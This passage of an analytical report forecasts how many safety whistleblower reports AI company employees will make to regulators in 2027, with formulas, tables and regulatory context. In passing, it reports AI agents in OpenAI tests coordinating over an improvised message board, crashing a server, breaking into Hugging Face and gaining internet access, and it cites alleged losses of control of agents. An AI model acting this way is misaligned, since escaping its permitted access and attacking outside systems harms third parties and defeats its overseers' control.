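The largest known changes in how a frontier company trains its models followed incidents. On 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would slow training and adopt new safeguards, citing the break-in and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

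A forecast of training pauses should therefore start from the rate of serious incidents and not from the rate of whistleblowing. The two are connected, though, because employees often see warning signs first. Not For Private Gain's account shows how much earlier someone could have acted:

- In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents from separate test environments talking to one another on an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance.
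- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public.

A report that stopped the tests in June could have prevented the break-in. Outsiders would then have seen almost nothing, so a record of visible impact undercounts reports that work early. But the staff who noticed the activity already had an internal channel, since some of them were responsible for responding to it. The failures were in understanding the activity and acting on it.

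Internal oversight can work without publicity too. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for two model releases to be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others. The public doesn't know whether an employee's concern prompted any of these delays.

Outsiders can sometimes find a possible violation in published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it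 violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

An insider would have added little by repeating this allegation, but one who knew what OpenAI's experts had privately concluded about the model's independence could have added a lot, because the company relied on their judgement and outsiders could not check it. A forecaster should therefore ask which part of a report an outsider couldn't have worked out.

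### What recipients can do with a report

| Recipient | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Penalties under SB 53; consumer protection law; agreements with OpenAI | Small penalties; expertise still growing |
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, test models, require changes, restrict a model, fine the company | Able to enforce these rules only since August 2026; no track record |
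| SEC | Investigate and fine companies that mislead investors | No authority over a danger that the company disclosed honestly |
| FTC | Demand information; sue over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | Suited to harm to users, less so to hidden test results |
| Congress | Demand documents, hold hearings, pass laws | Can't fine a company; legislation is slow |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown that his office will act against a frontier company. In January 2026 it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images made by the Grok chatbot, and a month later it was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to a Reuters interview in The Standard. But anyone could see those images online, so the case doesn't show how the office would handle a technical report from an insider. Bonta said he was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI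 programme. When Fortune asked about the Midas Project's allegation, the office would not say whether it was investigating.

The California attorney general has an extra basis for acting on reports about OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, it gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware 20 concessions. One was that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety decisions. Evidence from an employee that directors resumed dangerous tests for commercial reasons could therefore support action even if SB 53 did not apply. No similar agreement is known to cover the other frontier companies.

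The EU AI Office has the broadest powers over the models themselves. It can act before anyone is hurt, and its maximum fine grows with a company's turnover, so a company would find it much harder to ignore than a penalty under SB 53. But the Office may need to decide whether a company's risk assessment was adequate, which is harder than deciding whether a number in the accounts was false. A report with the original test results would help more than a summary from memory.

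In the United States, which federal body a whistleblower would report to depends on the harm. The FTC asked seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, how they test chatbots for harm to children, a subject that fits its consumer protection work. A researcher who wants to report that a model can evade monitoring has no equally obvious federal body to contact.

State agencies will have a larger role from 1 January 2027, when laws similar to SB 53 take effect in New York and Illinois. With more agencies receiving reports, it is more likely that at least one will understand a report and act on it. The agencies could also open duplicate investigations, which a forecaster should not count as separate changes.

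A well-documented report of a clear violation might have a 20% to 40% chance of leading a suitable regulator to do more than acknowledge it. For a report of an ambiguous danger that breaks no rule, 2% to 10% seems more realistic. Both ranges are judgements, and neither covers whether the company changes as a result.

### When executives have already given the warning

By the autumn of 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly warning that AI was advancing too fast, so an employee who says the same thing gives officials little new information. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has hidden a serious test result. A general warning might be only 1.2 times as likely from an employee of a company that has hidden a result as from an employee of one that hasn't, because employees of honest companies also worry about AI. It would raise the estimate to about 6%.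 A copy of the missing result might be 20 times as likely to turn up if the company has hidden one, and would raise the estimate to 51%.

General warnings from employees can still matter to people who distrust executives. Some suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. An employee who gives up shares to speak, as Jacob Coxon did, is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Employees can also dispute executives' usual reassurance that the company is managing the danger well.

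Public warnings from executives may also make specific disclosures more effective. Once a company's leaders have said that models could escape control, an employee no longer has to persuade officials that this is possible, and the company will struggle to call the employee's evidence far-fetched. The test results that sources described to Axios in November 2026, for example, are more useful to a regulator than another statement of concern.

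If executives have already made the same general warning, it seems reasonable to halve the estimated chance that an employee's version changes anything. This reduction doesn't apply to a specific fact that contradicts what the company has told the public.

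## A worked forecast and how to check it

Suppose a state agency wants to know how many reports staff of the five leading US AI companies will make to public authorities in 2027. It first has to decide what counts. A report counts if a current or former employee of one of these companies makes it to a regulator, prosecutor, legislator or other official, and if it concerns how the company tests, secures, monitors or releases its models. Several messages from one person about one problem count as one report. Internal reports and disclosures to journalists don't count.

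The formula is

expected reports = *N* × *s* × *r*

*N* is the number of insiders with relevant knowledge, *s* is the share of them who see something reportable during the year, and *r* is the share of those who take it to an authority. With illustrative round numbers, 2,000 × 10% × 5% gives 10 reports. A low case of 1,000 × 5% × 1% gives 0.5, and a high case of 4,000 × 20% × 10% gives 80. The agency couldn't do much with a range that wide, so it needs better inputs.

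### Replacing the round numbers

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, insiders with relevant knowledge | 1,300 | 2,200 | 3,700 |
| *s*, share who see something reportable | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| *r*, share of those who go to an authority | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Expected reports | 0.3 | 4 | 50 |

The values for *N* come from the earlier estimate of how many people know about evaluations, incidents, security or release decisions. That estimate leaves out former employees, so it is probably a little low.

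The central value for *s* is close to the 11.1% of federal employees who said they had seen wrongdoing in a year. Few of them had seen a danger to health or safety, but the 2,200 people in this forecast work much closer to the dangers than a typical federal employee does.

The incidents of 2026 are a reason to set the high value well above 12%. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had made deceptive claims about safety and endangered the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If ten employees learned about each incident, there would be more than 800 observations among perhaps 450 to 975 informed staff.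 A separate suit by four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that several companies were investigating thousands of such events.

Most people who see an incident still won't have anything to report, because the company may investigate, fix and disclose it. In this forecast, something is reportable if a reasonable insider would think an authority ought to know about it, whether or not the law protects the report. A new law then changes only *r*, so the forecaster can't accidentally count its effect in *s* as well.

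The federal survey is again the best starting point for *r*. Between 1.8% and 4.4% of witnesses went to Congress, law enforcement or the federal whistleblower agency, depending on how many went to more than one, so 3% is a reasonable middle value. AI staff have more to lose than federal employees, so the estimate for them is lower, at about 2.1%.

They also have weaker support. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, notes that California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Both points justify a further cut to about 1.5%. California pays no reward for these reports, so *r* needs no upward adjustment for money.

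### Counting each deterrent once

The cut from 3% to 2.1% is a single 30% reduction for equity and visas together. The earlier ranges suggest that equity might deter about 25% of would-be reporters and visa dependence about 10%. Out of 100 would-be reporters, 65 remain if these are entirely different people, and 75 remain if everyone deterred by visa dependence is also deterred by equity. The 30% reduction leaves 70, the midpoint of those two figures.

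The bigger mistake would be to subtract retaliation as a separate, third deterrent. People worry about their shares and visas mainly because the company might retaliate by dismissing them. If fear of retaliation deters 40 of the 100, treating the three groups as separate leaves 25 reporters. If those 40 include everyone deterred by equity or a visa, 60 remain. Federal employees fear reprisals too, so their reporting rate already reflects some of this effect.

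It is easy to make this mistake with published figures, such as those from a survey by the Movchan Agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the respondents had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. If people could give both reasons, between 42% and 82% gave at least one. None of these percentages belongs in the formula, because the respondents were AI workers, a much broader group than frontier staff, and speaking up in a meeting is very different from contacting an official.

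Adjusting for legal protection can cause the opposite error. The multiplier of 1.2 to 2 estimated earlier for reports to officials applies to a rate measured among employees without legal protection. Federal employees are already protected, so multiplying their rate would count the protection twice.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their central values.

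| Input changed | Reports at its low value | Reports at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| *s* | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| *r* | 1.3 | 11.9 |

The share who go to an authority matters most, closely followed by the share who see something reportable. Better headcounts would help much less.

The range of 0.3 to 50 is too wide, because all three inputs are very unlikely to be at their low or high values at once. Suppose each input has an 80% chance of lying within its range, varies independently of the others and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The expected number of reports then has an 80% chance of lying between about 0.9 and 18. Knowing *N* exactly would barely change that range, but knowing *r* exactly would narrow it to about 1.4 to 11. The inputs may not be independent, because a company that frightens its staff may also have more to hide. In that case a high *s* would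 tend to come with a low *r*, and the range would be narrower.

The actual number can also differ from the expected number by chance. Allowing for that, the probabilities are roughly:

- no reports: 12%
- one to three: 34%
- four to ten: 33%
- 11 to 30: 17%
- more than 30: 4%

The median is four reports, but a few very high outcomes raise the average to about eight. An agency staffing an office should plan for at least the average, since an office built for four reports would struggle with 20.

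### A new law or a serious incident

These figures assume that 2027 brings neither a new federal law nor another major public incident.

A federal law that protected warnings about dangers that break no law would raise *r*. Multiplying *r* by 1.5, near the middle of the earlier range, raises the forecast from four reports to about six. That assumes staff know about the law all year. Beri and Baker note that other whistleblower programmes started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them, so five reports may be more realistic for the first year.

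The law might also make the forecast harder to check. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws. If Congress combined a similar bill with whistleblower protection, staff might send more reports to federal agencies and fewer to California, or California might stop publishing figures on the reports it receives.

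A public incident could have a much larger effect. A panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max in flight on 5 January 2024. Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 126 whistleblower tips about Boeing from that day to the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The daily rate was about 28 times that of 2023.

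Applying Boeing's factor of 28 to every AI company would be a mistake, because the surge concerned one company, Boeing's employees already had a specialised safety regulator to report to, and the starting count of 11 is small enough for chance to affect the factor. Suppose an incident happens halfway through 2027 at an AI company that employs 30% of the industry's informed staff, and reports from that company rise tenfold for the rest of the year. The company's expected reports in those six months go from 0.6 to 6, and the industry's total for the year goes from 4 to about 9. With a factor of 28, the total would be about 20.

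The company's response could limit the increase. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three wrote in a joint letter that communications about their dismissal were making current employees "afraid to speak" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to the break-in. Whichever account is right, colleagues who believe the researchers will be less willing to report.

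| Scenario | Change | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 4 |
| Federal law, known all year | *r* rises to 2.25% | 6 |
| Serious incident at one company | Its reports rise tenfold for six months | 9 |

A forecaster who gives another serious incident even odds, and the law the 10% chance suggested earlier, would arrive at about seven reports.

### How many reports lead to a visible change

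The number of visible changes depends partly on how often regulators act on reports. The earlier ranges for that chance were 20% to 40% for a clear violation and 2% to 10% for an ambiguous danger. If half the reports are of each kind, the midpoints average 18%. If 40% of those actions make a difference, as in the earlier example, about 7% of reports lead to a change. Four reports would then lead to about 0.3 changes on average, which means a 25% chance of at least one. Investigations are slow and often confidential, so the chance of seeing a change by the end of 2027 is perhaps half that.

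Boeing offers a rough comparison. By August 2024 the FAA had 16 pending enforcement cases against the company, half of them opened since the blowout, according to Fortune (2024). If each of the eight new cases had come from a different tip, about 6% of the 126 tips would have led to a case. The true share is probably lower because the FAA was also investigating the accident itself. There is reason to expect a smaller share in California, where, according to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a reported danger breaks no law.

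California's suit against OpenAI should count as a result of the Hugging Face attack unless evidence emerges that an insider's report prompted the investigation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general's office opened the investigation in September, after the attack, and later served a subpoena. The complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI, but that warning is public dissent rather than whistleblowing.

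AIWI credits most of the 16 anonymous press disclosures with some consequence, but its descriptions often can't show that the disclosure caused it. For example, AIWI says French police raided xAI's offices days after the Washington Post reported on sexual images made by Grok. But it also says criminal investigations "expanded" afterwards, so at least some were already under way, and police would rarely plan a raid in a few days on the basis of a news story.

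### What California will publish

SB 53 provides the first official count of reports by AI employees. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports under the act. California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that date as the first due date.

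The edition due on 1 January 2028 will be the one to test a forecast for 2027, because that first edition will cover reports that the office reviewed before 2027. The first edition can still help correct the inputs. If it shows 15 reports for 2026, a central value of 1.5% for *r* is probably much too low.

The attorney general has to leave out anything that would compromise:

- the confidentiality of a covered employee;
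- a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity;
- public safety or national security;
- compliance with other state or federal laws.

Small numbers could make the first of these important. Even a brief description might identify someone from a small team, so the office could publish very little. Outsiders can't get the missing details through a public records request because the act exempts these reports.

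The count will leave out many reports, including those from employees outside the covered group, those made to federal agencies or Congress, and those the office has received but not yet reviewed. The attorney general also doesn't have to name companies or say what happened after each report. The act may also have covered few companies in early 2026. LawAI wrote that in January only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have used enough computing power to fall under it.

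Suppose half of the expected four reports go to California's attorney general, covered employees make 60% of those, and the office reviews 80% of them in time. About one report would then appear in the January 2028 edition. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the edition has roughly a 60% chance of showing at least one.

### Scoring the forecast

Nobody will know the true total for 2027, so the forecaster should also make predictions about evidence that will become public. A good example is "The January 2028 edition will show at least one report." The Brier score grades such a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

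The forecaster can score the forecast for the five bands listed earlier by taking the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct band. If a later audit finds six reports, the score is ln 0.33, or about −1.1. A forecaster who had given each band 20% would score −1.6, which is worse because it is further from zero. The law and incident scenarios need their own bands, and the forecaster should score only the scenario that happens.

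A single year's score says little about skill. It is more useful to test each input separately.

| Evidence | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's yearly report | Reports by covered employees | Leaves out most other reports |
| Federal regulators' statistics | Whether tips are rising | Rarely separate AI staff from other senders |
| Court filings | Retaliation; what companies told investigators | Contain allegations; settlements hide many cases |
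| Press disclosures | Whether insiders are choosing journalists instead | Depend on reporters' interest and search methods |
| Repeated anonymous surveys | *s* and internal reporting | Too few external reporters to measure *r* |

Court filings may appear early, even though employment suits take a long time. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation, and the court must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. Such a request could become public long before any ruling on the main claim.

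Answers to legislators can also help check the forecast. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns and requested a reply by 13 November 2026.

AIWI's survey could provide the missing figures on how many people see something worrying, especially if AIWI asks the same questions every year and recruits people in the same way. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, so it may publish only an industry average. Even a successful survey would give only a rough estimate of *r*. If two of 100 witnesses who answered had gone to an authority, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

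### What a rise or a silence means

If reports double from four to eight, twice as many people may have seen something to report, or the same number may have seen something and been twice as likely to report it. They may be more likely to report because they trust the recipient more, or only because they have learned that it exists.

These explanations are hard to separate in Boeing's internal reports. Submissions to its Speak Up system rose by more than 500% in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. In FOX Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year*, a company spokesperson attributed the rise to more promotion of the system and called it a sign of progress. Promotion probably did matter, but Boeing had an interest in the favourable explanation, and the blowout in the same quarter could also have made employees take defects more seriously.

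AI companies could produce a similar rise. OpenAI's January 2026 whistleblowing policy links to the California attorney general's hotline, according to an article in The Information that AIWI quotes, so more staff may use the hotline just because they now know about it. Debevoise expects more AI complaints even though regulators have been enforcing less and paying lower awards, so a rise wouldn't necessarily mean that staff trust regulators more.

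The details of the reports can help separate the explanations. If many reports concern events from before a publicity campaign, awareness or trust is a more likely cause than new wrongdoing. If the number of reports rises but the share that investigators confirm falls, people may be reporting weaker concerns. If the number and the confirmed share both rise, an increase in wrongdoing becomes more plausible.

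California will also publish yearly totals of critical safety incidents, which could show whether there is more to report. But even the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the state's disclosure rules, so these totals could stay at zero in a bad year.

A year without reports is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that a company is safe or that its employees are afraid to report. Suppose 20 people at a safe company see something reportable during the year, and each has a 2% chance of going to an authority. At a company where employees are afraid, 200 people see something reportable, and each has a 0.2% chance. Both companies have about a 67% chance of producing no reports that year.

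Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Because the warnings stayed inside the company, an outsider in the spring of 2026 might have mistaken the lack of known reports to officials for a good sign about OpenAI's testing.

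### Common errors

Several errors come from counting things that aren't reports. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led to a surge of public attention to AI risk, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but he revealed no hidden incident. Later that month, a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate in a letter that "multiple whistleblower accounts" called for a strong response (ARI, 2026). Adding those accounts to a tally could count the same people twice or include people who had only dissented.

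The table shows what other errors would do to the central forecast of four reports and 0.3 changes.

| Error | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using the 9.8% of Anthropic staff who signed an open letter as *r* | Too high | 26 reports |
| Using the 83% of famous whistleblowers who went outside as *r* | Far too high | About 220 reports |
| Applying *r* to all 25,000 or so employees instead of to witnesses | Far too high | 375 reports |
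| Multiplying a rate from protected workers by 1.5 for legal protection | Too high | 6 reports |
| Subtracting equity, visas and retaliation as if they deterred different people | Too low | 1.4 reports |
| Treating California's count as the total | Too low | About 1 report |
| Counting only reports that reach the news | Too low | Probably 0 or 1 report |
| Crediting every report with whatever happened next | Too high for impact | Up to 4 changes |
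| Ignoring accidents that an early report prevented | Too low for impact | Possibly 0 changes |

Checking only the total can miss two errors that offset each other. For example, a forecaster who used the signing share as *r* and then treated the three deterrents as separate would get about nine reports, which is well within the range above.
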